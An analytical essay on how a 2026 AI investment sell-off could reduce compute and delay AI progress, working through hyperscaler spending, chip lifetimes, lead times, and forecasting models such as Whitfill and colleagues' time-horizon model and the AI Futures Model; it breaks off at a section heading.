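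Later evidence is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that all four companies kept to their 2026 spending plans at the end of October, even though Alphabet's shares had just had a record fall. Makers of AI servers would be among the first to notice cancelled orders, but in late November Dell raised its annual forecasts for the third time this year and its rival HPE raised its revenue outlook.

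A cut would most likely appear in plans for 2027. The consensus among analysts is that the four hyperscalers will spend $1.04 trillion that year. Jefferies warns that they could spend less and thinks AI investment may have peaked or entered a "mid-cycle correction". The companies' next quarterly results, early in 2027, will be the first to cover a full quarter of the sell-off.

Hyperscalers have usually been able to ignore market downturns because their older businesses brought in more cash than they invested. That protection has weakened. Amazon's cash flow after investment was minus $35 billion in the third quarter and Alphabet's was minus $9 billion, according to NDTV Profit (2026). J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects hyperscalers to invest about $5.5 trillion by 2030 and to fund only a quarter of it from cash flow and share sales. They would have to borrow most of the rest, so a long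 credit squeeze would affect even the strongest companies. For now, they have good reason to keep building, because Amazon's cloud sales rose 39 percent over the year and Google's rose 103 percent.

Signed contracts also keep spending up for a while. CoreWeave's customers have agreed to buy $132.5 billion of computing services in the coming years, up from $104 billion at the end of June. But these contracts sustain spending only if the customers can pay, and about $22 billion of them are with OpenAI. If Anthropic's revenue fell short of expectations, it could not easily stop paying for the compute it has committed to buy, so it would have to cut other spending.

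Politics could reduce construction even where finance is available. Several candidates who opposed new data centres won seats in the US midterm elections in early November, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. On 5 November the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4 percent. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the sell-off to midterm voters' support for limits on data centres. The Democrats' victory also led investors to expect tougher regulation and more obstacles to construction, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Investors were still reacting mainly to what might happen in 2027. New limits would mostly affect sites where construction has not started. If limits began in 2027 and a data centre takes two years to build, the loss of compute would come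 around 2029.

### Installed chips keep working

Available compute depends on the total stock of working chips, and each year's capital expenditure adds to that stock. If purchases halve, the stock can keep growing for years, as long as companies add more computing power than they retire.

Suppose chips last five years and the computing power companies buy has been growing 2.5-fold each year, about the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. If they buy 100 units this year, they bought 40, 16, 6.4 and 2.6 in the four years before, so they have 165 in total. Purchases then halve to 50 units a year and stay there. In the first year after the cut, companies add 50 units and retire only 2.6, so their total rises to 212. It keeps rising through year four and falls in year five, when the 100 units bought in the year before the cut wear out.

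The right-hand column of the table assumes that companies halve their spending instead, and that a dollar buys 49 percent more computing power each year, as it has since 2023. Half the budget then buys 75 units in the first year and more each year after that.

| Years after the shock | No shock | Computing power bought halves | Spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| 1 | 412 | 212 | 237 |
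| 2 | 1,031 | 256 | 342 |
| 3 | 2,578 | 290 | 491 |
| 4 | 6,444 | 300 | 697 |

No one in this example has less compute than before the shock, but after two years the stock is only a quarter to a third of what it would have been. Its growth also slows immediately, from 150 percent a year to 29 percent if purchases of computing power halve. A laboratory that needs ever larger training runs would notice the difference within a year.

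The five-year lifetime is an assumption, but it matters little at first because more than 60 percent of the stock is from the latest year. With a three-year lifetime, the stock would rise from 156 to 190 in the first year and 200 in the second, then drop to 150 in the third.

Chips also need electricity and a building, so they run only while somebody pays for both. If CoreWeave failed to repay its new loan, the lenders could take the chips and would have a strong incentive to keep renting them out.

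### Lead times

Purchases themselves take time to fall, because companies order capacity long before they can use it. The time from the decision to the use is the lead time, and bigger projects have longer ones. Epoch AI made these estimates for a single AI company in 2025:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
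| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Pay for a new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Epoch AI argues from these figures that compute growth will slow even without a crash. The returns on AI are uncertain, so investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase at once. They would rather grow perhaps tenfold at a time and see what each step earns before paying for the next. They can't see this until the new capacity is in use, and each tenfold increase in project size adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but after allowing for lead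 times, Epoch AI expects one around 2035.

The lead times are rough, and determined companies can build faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years would have been normal. Epoch AI accepts that lead times may lengthen only half as fast as it assumes. Its premise that investors wait to see returns before they invest again is more doubtful, because over the following year they mostly didn't wait. Hyperscalers doubled their spending, and Anthropic signed commitments that run to 2045. The slowdown that Epoch AI expected had not appeared in spending by the third quarter of 2026. But investors who don't wait have more money at stake when doubts arise, and those doubts can affect many projects at once. The sell-off may be a less orderly version of the pause that Epoch AI expected.

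In a downturn, lead times first soften the loss of compute and then prolong it. If investors approved no new gigawatt sites in 2027 and each site took two years to build, the sites approved in 2025 and 2026 would still open in 2027 and 2028. No new sites would open in 2029, possibly long after share prices had recovered. Chip factories take four or five years, so a factory that wasn't ordered in 2027 would leave a gap in chip supply in 2031 or 2032.

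Physical delays can also make finance more expensive. *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026) reports that the rating agency S&P downgraded the debt of Edged Compute, a data-centre company, because power transmission problems had delayed the opening of its Chicago site to 2028.

### The share of compute left for research

AI developers divide their compute between research and customers, and they can change the split much faster than they can build a data centre. Epoch AI therefore thinks leading developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slows.

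A rough calculation shows why it would not last longer. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year in dollars, or about 3.3-fold in computing power if chips improve by 49 percent a year. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, its share of the total must grow about 1.5-fold each year. If the share starts at a third (an assumption), it reaches half after one year and more than three quarters after two, and would pass 100 percent during the third.

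Moving compute to research gives a one-time gain. If a company already uses half its compute for research and moves the rest there, its research compute doubles, which equals about five months of growth at a rate of fivefold per year. The company would also lose its customers, because it would have no compute left to serve them.

A funding squeeze may well push compute the other way, from research to customers. Customers bring in cash now, while experiments cost money now and lead to better models only later, so a company that needs cash has good reason to take chips away from its researchers if customers still want more. Demand can also use up a lot of compute. Meta told investors in October that its new AI app, Muse, was proving extremely compute-intensive. If a company had split its compute evenly between research and customers, moving a quarter of the total to customers would halve research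 compute, and the change would not show up in its capital expenditure or number of chips.

Weak demand, by contrast, frees up chips for research but leaves less money to rent them. OpenAI may be closer to this situation, since the reports of its stalled revenue mention slowing demand from both businesses and consumers.

### Why compute growth would slow without a crash

As with training compute, the computing power that companies buy grows both because they spend more and because chips improve. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose 108 percent in a year, to 2.08 times its earlier level. If performance per dollar improved by its usual 49 percent, the computing power they bought grew about 3.1-fold (2.08 × 1.49).

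This estimate is probably too high. Capital expenditure also pays for land and buildings, and the computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Chips may also be getting cheaper more slowly than usual. Analysts at the bank Barclays think component shortages have pushed up prices, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026). Still, the same method gives a fair idea of how slower spending would affect compute.

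| Growth in spending | Growth in computing power bought | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 108% a year, as in the third quarter of 2026 | 3.1-fold a year | 2.0 years |
| 39% a year, the consensus for 2027 | 2.1-fold a year | 3.2 years |
| 2.1% a year, in line with the US economy | 1.5-fold a year | 5.5 years |

The middle row compares analysts' consensus forecast of $1.04 trillion for 2027 with The Business Times' figure of roughly $750 billion for big technology companies' AI spending in 2026. Even analysts who expect no crash therefore expect spending growth to slow markedly.

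Growth in spending has to slow eventually because the size of the economy limits it. At the third-quarter pace, the four companies spend about $808 billion a year. If that kept growing by 108 percent annually, it would reach about $31 trillion in five years, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. Long before then, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, so nearly all further growth in compute would have to come from better chips. The US economy grew by 2.1 percent in the year to September 2026, and Jefferies attributes two thirds of that growth to AI-related investment.

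The no-shock path of compute therefore flattens, and a given loss causes a longer delay on a flatter path. A shock that permanently halves compute sets it back about five months if compute is growing fivefold a year, but about 20 months if it is growing 1.5-fold a year.

### The crash as cause and as evidence

A crash can slow AI progress by making money scarce, so that companies buy fewer chips and researchers get less done. But shares may also fall because investors have learned that AI is less useful than they had hoped. The crash is then evidence about the technology, and forecasters should lower their estimate of the no-shock path itself. A crash that only revealed this disappointment would cause no delay, because AI would arrive later than people had expected but no later than it would have without the crash.

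On 4 December technology shares fell after the report about OpenAI's revenue. According to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Move Sharply Lower As AI Concerns Resurface* (2026), people familiar with the matter blamed the weak sales in large part on a poor reception for the company's newest model, GPT-6.2. But GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index in mid-November, so a model can apparently be among the most capable in the world and still sell badly. Competition may explain some of the weak sales, since Anthropic's shares rose 4 percent on 4 December.

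Much of the sell-off had little to do with AI's capabilities. US inflation was 3.8 percent, the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, the government had announced new tariffs, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was in a leadership crisis. Croucher (2026) interprets the fall as investors' judgment of how companies finance AI in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, and points out that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.8 billion.

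The more serious doubts are about profits. The research firm Gartner estimates that the owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue to earn a 12 percent return on the investment already announced, and that they will get at most $3.6 trillion between 2027 and 2030. If Gartner is right, investors will lose a great deal of money and spending will probably fall, but the models could still keep improving. The evidence so far suggests that the sell-off matters much more as a possible cause of slower progress than as a sign that the technology has disappointed.

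Forecasters can easily count the same bad news twice. Suppose a forecaster puts the odds that AI is disappointing at 3 to 7, or 30 percent. She then reads that OpenAI's sales have stalled, which she considers twice as likely if AI is disappointing as if it isn't. Her odds rise to 6 to 7, or 46 percent. The next day, shares fall because traders have read the same report. If she doubles her odds again, they rise to 12 to 7, or 63 percent, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

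She can make the same mistake with compute. If she has already lowered her forecast of AI spending because revenue stalled, she has allowed for a cut in capital expenditure six months later, and she should subtract more only if the cut is deeper than she expected. She also shouldn't lower her compute forecast once because investors expect less construction and again when less is built.

Tests of new models are better evidence about the technology than share prices are, even though the benchmarks have faults. A forecaster with recent test results can rely mostly on them to estimate how AI would progress without the shock, and use the crash in share prices mainly to estimate how much compute researchers will lose.

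## Forecasting models that cut the compute

Forecasters need a model to convert an estimated loss of research compute into a delay in AI progress. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much later AI would reach long time horizons if compute grew more slowly than before. Forecasters using the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI gradually takes over AI research, have since estimated how much slower progress would be at a company that lost nine tenths of its research compute. Both groups conclude that compute matters a great deal, but their figures are not directly comparable because the first estimate assumes slower growth in compute, while the second assumes a sudden drop followed by no further growth.

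### Why time horizons might follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with experiment compute as the only research input. They also observe that time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. They reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, guessing which chips the company used, what it paid and how fully it used them. On a logarithmic chart, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons form roughly straight lines with almost the same slope.

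Their main result follows in a few steps. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates. If 1 percent more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ (gamma) percent, then

horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + algorithm growth)

In the long run, Jones's equation makes algorithms grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If companies also keep dividing research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both parts grow at the same rate as the total, and

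horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × research compute growth

Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the ratio of those rates, γ, must have been steady too. If γ stays constant, horizon growth will remain proportional to compute growth, and halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. With their value of 0.95 for λ/β, horizons should grow about 0.9 times as fast as research compute, which is consistent with the two nearly parallel lines.

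Just under half of the growth in effective compute then comes from better algorithms. If algorithms improved at the same pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by only about a quarter. The model doubles that slowdown because it assumes that compute also drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. It also rules out the possibility that AI could speed up its own software research without more compute.

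The two straight lines cannot show that compute was the cause. OpenAI's staff and budget were growing too, and any input that grew exponentially would fit about as well. Compute growth also did not slow between 2019 and 2025, so the data contain no example of the event the model is supposed to predict.

If the model is right, though, it is easy to apply to a shock. The time horizon depends on the current level of research compute, so a delay in compute delays the time horizon by the same amount. But the formula ignores the adjustment period. It implies that progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing, whereas Jones's equation implies that progress would slow gradually.

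### The Llama and Qwen test

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but use the same algorithms. They chose two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. If γ is constant, a chart of time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

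They estimated most of the time horizons indirectly from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation.

The lines levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text. The larger ones therefore had less text relative to their size, and some models used their compute less efficiently than others. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model, using a standard formula for how training error depends on model size and data. This raised the R² to 0.949.

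This is decent evidence that the time horizon rises steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. But it comes from only two model families, both from before reasoning models, and some levelling off remains. The test also deliberately holds algorithms constant, so it doesn't test the more disputed assumption that algorithms improve in step with experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited.

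They also used γ to estimate how fast algorithms have been improving, by subtracting the growth in training compute from the growth in effective compute inferred from the time horizons. The result is about 3.5-fold a year, in line with earlier work, but the 95 percent interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

### The forecast and why harder milestones slip more

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, reported in September 2025 in Efrati and Muppidi's *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028.

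AI would first complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2029 on the old trend and in 2033 on the slower path. The slower path delays week-long tasks at the same reliability by about two years, and month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability by seven years.

A simplified version shows why the delays differ so much. Suppose horizon growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. Each year of progress due after that takes three years, so a milestone due at the end of 2028 arrives two years late, one due at the end of 2029 four years late, and one due at the end of 2030 six years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because they are due later, so more of the progress they need falls in the slow period. Requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent has a similar effect because it also makes milestones due later. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*,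 a short post on METR's data, estimates that the higher requirement postpones month-long tasks by about a year on the long-run trend.

The forecast shows slower growth, with delays that keep lengthening, because it assumes that compute growth never picks up again.

### Adding researchers and diminishing returns

In one variant, Whitfill and colleagues count human researchers as well as experiment compute. They give researchers about two thirds of the weight, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI, and assume the company's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

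Researchers have a large weight in the model but contribute little to the growth in time horizons, because research compute has been growing far faster than staff. If compute grows fivefold a year, staff growth supplies only about an eighth of the growth in time horizons, and only that eighth would remain if compute stopped growing entirely.

The variant suits a compute shock such as an export ban, because a company can still hire after one. After a funding shock, hiring would probably slow too, and if it slowed in proportion, the loss would return to 50 percent.

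Another variant allows for diminishing returns, so that each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a smaller proportion than the last. This fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and makes the delays much longer. Week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two, because they require more compute and so come further into the slow period. If returns increase instead, the main forecast overstates the delay.

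*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Model, gives a reason to expect increasing returns. AI may eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The time horizon would then be infinite, so its growth would have to accelerate at some point. This argument does not show when, and it is compatible with diminishing returns for the next few years.

The assumption that companies keep the same split between training and experiments matters less. In the variant with diminishing returns, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of research compute, so a company could double its training compute by cutting experiments by 11 percent. With their main parameters, that would lengthen the time horizon by about 30 percent once the loss of experiments had taken effect. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, this is less than three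 months of progress, and the company could not repeat the shift many times.

### Did compute speed up after 2024?

We can now test the model's claim about proportional growth against data that did not go into it. Since 2024 the time horizon has doubled about every four months instead of every seven, which is 75 percent faster growth on a logarithmic scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen faster. If research compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to grow about elevenfold a year for the model to explain the shorter doubling time.

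Nothing suggests that it did. OpenAI's total computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* (2026). That is roughly a tripling each year, with no clear acceleration. (Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power grew faster than electricity use.)

The largest training systems show the same pattern. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates their speed at 7.2×10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022 and 10²⁰ in 2024, and projects 1.1×10²¹ for 2026. These figures imply growth of about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2024 and 3.3-fold a year from 2024 to 2026. Epoch AI finds slower growth for leading AI supercomputers, at 2.5-fold a year since 2019. METR's researchers at Anthropic also ruled out faster scaling of training compute as the reason for the company's recent acceleration.

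None of these sources measures research compute directly. A company could have made research compute grow faster than the total by moving compute from customers to experiments, but not for long. If research started with a third of the total and grew elevenfold a year while the total grew fourfold, it would use all the compute in about a year.

Growth in the time horizon has probably not stayed proportional to compute growth. The effect of a future compute shock depends on why progress sped up. Reasoning models and other new methods may have made each unit of compute more productive, in which case halving compute growth could still halve horizon growth. Or the extra growth may come from a source independent of compute growth, such as help from AI. In that case, compute growth still contributes as much as it did before, about 1.7 of the present 3 doublings a year, and halving it would reduce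 horizon growth by about 0.86 doublings a year, or 29 percent.

A range of 29 to 50 percent is a reasonable starting point for the effect of halving compute growth, though both ends are uncertain. AI's help with research may need a lot of compute, which would move the estimate closer to 50 percent.

The speed-up also undermines the forecast's dates. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that AI will reach month-long tasks, which it counts as 167 hours, at the end of 2029 on the long-run trend and the end of 2027 on the faster one. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 3.8 doublings, which would happen by spring 2028 at one doubling every seven months, or by spring 2027 at one every four. Even allowing for METR's wide error margins, 2033 now looks too late unless progress slows sharply very soon. On the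 faster trend, AI would reach the milestone before the slowdown in OpenAI's planned compute even began, so the slowdown would delay longer tasks instead.

### OpenAI's compute plans since the forecast

OpenAI has changed its plans several times since Whitfill and colleagues used them. In September 2025 it expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030 and another $100 billion on reserve servers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. By November, one of its investors was asking how it could afford $1.4 trillion of commitments. In February 2026 the company told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in*.

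That number reportedly rose by a quarter in July, from $600 billion to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). OODA Loop's *OpenAI's planned cloud spending hits $750 billion as computing efforts ramp up* (2026) attributed this increase, which followed an earlier one, to new agreements with cloud providers. A company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan warns that this figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" and may include items that the February one left out (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

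The later plans are therefore between two thirds and nine tenths higher than the $450 billion of September 2025. A generous assumption is that this would double OpenAI's research compute from 2028 onwards. If compute were then growing 1.6-fold a year (fourfold annual growth slowed to a third of its logarithmic rate), the doubling would bring later milestones forward by about a year and a half. That would offset a substantial part of the four-year delay for month-long tasks, but delays would still lengthen unless the growth rate also improved.

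OpenAI's ability to carry out these plans is much less certain than it was in July. The presentation assumed that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but revenue has since stalled. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors have reduced their commitments to the company's funding round. In November Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that local opposition might delay some of its data centres (The Business Times, *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*).

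OpenAI still has about $750 billion in computing commitments through the end of the decade and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A forecaster updating the model today should treat the July plans as an optimistic case and also run a lower compute path.

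### A tenfold cut in research compute

The proportional rule works for compute that grows more slowly, but it handles a sudden, very large cut badly. If a company lost nine tenths of its compute, the rule would predict that its time horizon would immediately become several times shorter, but the company would keep its best model and go on improving it.

The AI Futures Model can account for a cut in compute. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI needs before it can do all of a company's coding, then simulates AI taking over more of the research. Its authors stress that only some of its parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

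To model the tenfold cut, forecasters changed how the model counts compute. They treat training compute as a flow, the amount a company uses each year, and capability as the stock that builds up from it. Each year's training adds to the stock at that year's algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm makes future training more productive but doesn't change what past training contributed.

Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute at an efficiency of 1, so its effective compute is 100. A shock then cuts the compute it adds each year from 100 units to 10. Over the next year its algorithms become twice as efficient. Efficiency averages about 1.4 over that year, so the 10 new units add about 14 to its effective compute, which rises to about 114.

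The usual method multiplies cumulative training compute by the latest algorithmic efficiency. That gives 110 × 2 = 220, which is too high, as if the company had retrained its old models with the new algorithms without using any more compute. Cutting the cumulative compute tenfold, from 100 to 10, gives too low a figure because it leaves out a model that the company still has.

The example also shows why progress falls tenfold at first and then partly recovers. Before the shock, the company was adding 100 percent of its stock a year, and just afterwards it adds 10 percent. A year later its 10 units are worth 20, added to a stock of 114, so growth is about 18 percent. Growth keeps recovering until capability advances in step with algorithms. It doesn't return to its old rate, because the company also has less compute for experiments, so its algorithms improve more slowly than they would have.

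### Deriving the slowdown factor

Suppose progress is N times slower after the cut. We can calculate N by comparing two companies with equally capable models. One company's research compute stays fixed at the old level, and the other's stays fixed at a tenth of that. N depends on how much more efficient the second company's algorithms are, and there are two ways to derive N from this difference.

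One way is through training. With equally efficient algorithms, the company with a tenth of the compute would add to its stock ten times more slowly. If its algorithms are twice as efficient, it is only five times slower. In general, if it is N times slower, its algorithms are 10/N times as efficient. It must have better algorithms, because it reached the same capability with less compute.

The other way is through research. Let r be the factor by which research effort falls when compute is cut tenfold. Better algorithms also make further improvement harder to find, by the advantage in efficiency raised to the power β. Algorithms therefore improve r × (10/N)^β times more slowly. Once capability advances in step with algorithms, this must also equal N:

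N = r × (10/N)^β

Solving for N gives

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

The forecasters asked AI researchers how much ten times the experiment compute would increase research effort, and settled on a factor of about 2.5. With r = 2.5 and β = 1.7, N is about 6. The company with less compute then has algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as the other company's at any given capability. Its research is 2.5 times slower because it has less experiment compute, and a further 2.4 times slower because it has already made the easier discoveries.

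The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If β is very large, new algorithms are almost impossible to find, so the company can't compensate for its lost hardware and progress is ten times slower. If β is close to zero, ideas don't get harder to find, so only the loss of research effort matters and progress is 2.5 times slower. If research effort fell as much as compute did (r = 10), N would be 10 for any β.

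Simulations with many parameter values give a median slowdown of about 6, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now. If they are improving quickly for a given growth in research effort, β must be low and the slowdown is milder. With r at 2.5, a β of 0.3 gives a slowdown of 3.4, a β of 1 gives 5, and a β of 3 gives 7.1.

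The slowdown also depends on the survey answer, r. With β at 1.7, an r of 1.5 gives a slowdown of about 5 and an r of 5 gives nearly 8. Researchers have rarely had to work with a tenth of their usual compute, so their answers are educated guesses. The formula also assumes that each further cut of the same proportion reduces research effort by the same proportion.

The timing of the cut makes little difference. If the cut comes two years before AI can do all the coding, the estimated slowdown is about 5 instead of 6. The real slowdown may be somewhat larger, because the model treats all training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes have to start from scratch, for example to use a new network design, and that takes much longer with a tenth of the compute.

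Few funding shocks would remove nine tenths of a company's compute, but the formula also works for smaller cuts. With the same parameters, a company that loses half its research compute progresses about 1.7 times more slowly than one whose compute stays constant.

### Frozen compute and growing compute

Both companies in the "six times slower" estimate have already lost the rapid compute growth that today's AI progress relies on, so the figure does not measure a slowdown from today's pace.

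Suppose instead that a company loses nine tenths of its research compute and then resumes growing it fivefold a year. Its compute returns to the old level after 17 months and stays 17 months behind the no-shock path. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, its time horizons eventually settle 17 months behind too. The same tenfold cut causes either a modest constant delay or one that keeps growing, depending on whether compute growth resumes.

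Other runs of the AI Futures Model come closer to the question that Whitfill and colleagues asked. With one forecaster's parameters, AI can do all of a company's coding in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, this happens in 2039, which makes the wait from the start of 2027 about four times as long. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it happens in March 2031, about 2.2 years after the stop instead of 1.2. The later stop causes a shorter delay because compute has had two more years to grow and less progress remains to be made.

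A rough calculation explains the factor of four. Growth in experiment compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort, and growth in the number of human researchers accounts for the rest. Without growth in compute, algorithmic progress would eventually fall to 30 percent of its old rate, but because the slowdown is gradual, it would average about half the old rate over the period. If algorithms account for half of all progress and growing training compute for the other half, overall progress would average about a quarter of its old rate.

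Whitfill and colleagues' main formula removes all progress when compute stops growing, while their variant that includes researchers keeps about an eighth of it. The models therefore disagree by a factor of two or more about the effect of a complete stop, largely because the AI Futures runs include the gradual fading that the formula omits. They agree that a long freeze in compute would slow progress far more than a drop after which growth resumes.

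| | Whitfill and colleagues | AI Futures estimate for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How late are milestones if compute grows more slowly? | How much longer does the same progress take with a tenth of the compute? |
| Holds fixed | The split between training and experiments, and the effect of effective compute on time horizons | Research compute, frozen at the old level in one case and at a tenth of it in the other |
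| Predicts | Halving compute growth halves horizon growth; month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 | Progress is about 6 times slower (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8) |
| Leaves out | The adjustment period, AI's help with research, and data shortages | Later growth in compute, data as a separate limit, training runs that start from scratch, and AI's help in designing and making chips |

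## How far better algorithms depend on more compute

Whitfill and colleagues and the AI Futures forecasters both assume that a laboratory with less compute finds better algorithms more slowly. If they are wrong, a compute shock removes only one of the two sources of growth in effective compute. Suppose that each year training compute normally grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, but then compute stops growing for two years. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute ends up at 1/25 of what it would have been without the shock, a delay of about 1.2 years. If algorithms stop improving too, it ends up at 1/225, a delay of the full two years.

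### Finding a method and profiting from it

Better algorithms can depend on compute in two ways. Researchers need compute for experiments to find a method and check that it works. Some methods, called scale-dependent algorithms, also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats shortages of experiment compute and training compute as separate bottlenecks. Running fewer experiments slows discovery, while smaller training runs reduce what a company gains from the methods it already has, even if its researchers are as productive as ever.

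Finding the Transformer took little compute, but its benefits come mostly at large scale. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in their paper took about 4×10¹⁹ operations, less than a ten-millionth of what xAI used to train Grok 4.

Barnett made the same estimate for 36 innovations behind two openly available models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers could have developed about half of these innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

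His figures leave out failed experiments and the later work that confirmed each method at larger scale, so they understate the compute the research used. The count also gives a small refinement the same weight as the Transformer. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations.

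A laboratory that loses compute can run smaller experiments, but the results may be misleading. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found predictions based on small models unreliable. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described many improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Anson Ho reports in his 2026 guide for Epoch AI.

The best-known mistake of this kind concerned how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times the data. Their answer was wrong partly because their test models were small. The current rule, from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla after its model, is to increase both equally, which would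 make each about 3.2 times as large. Until then, developers who followed the earlier advice wasted compute, and they wasted more as their models grew.

### How one method can look like steady progress

Scale dependence also makes it hard to tell how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small training run, but cuts it twentyfold for a run 625 times as large. A company adopts the method in year zero and then increases its training compute fivefold a year, without improving the method any further. If the saving rises by the same percentage each year, the results look like this:

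| Year | Training compute | Saving from the method | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2-fold | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.6-fold | 18 |
| 2 | 25 | 6.3-fold | 158 |
| 3 | 125 | 11-fold | 1,406 |
| 4 | 625 | 20-fold | 12,500 |

Comparing each year's model with the old method suggests that algorithms are improving by 78 percent a year, even though nobody has had a new idea since year zero. The apparent improvement disappears when each model is compared with the previous year's method instead.

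If compute stops growing after year two, the saving stays at 6.3-fold and apparent algorithmic progress stops immediately, even if every researcher keeps working. When compute starts growing again, the saving grows again too, so a two-year freeze causes a two-year delay. A company that has to shrink its training runs also loses part of the saving. If it goes from 625 units of compute back to 125, the saving drops from 20-fold to 11-fold, so the effective compute of a new run falls about ninefold instead of fivefold.

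Most estimates of algorithmic progress ignore this possibility. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes in its main analysis that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and leaves it to later work to measure how far that is true.

### Old and new language models compared

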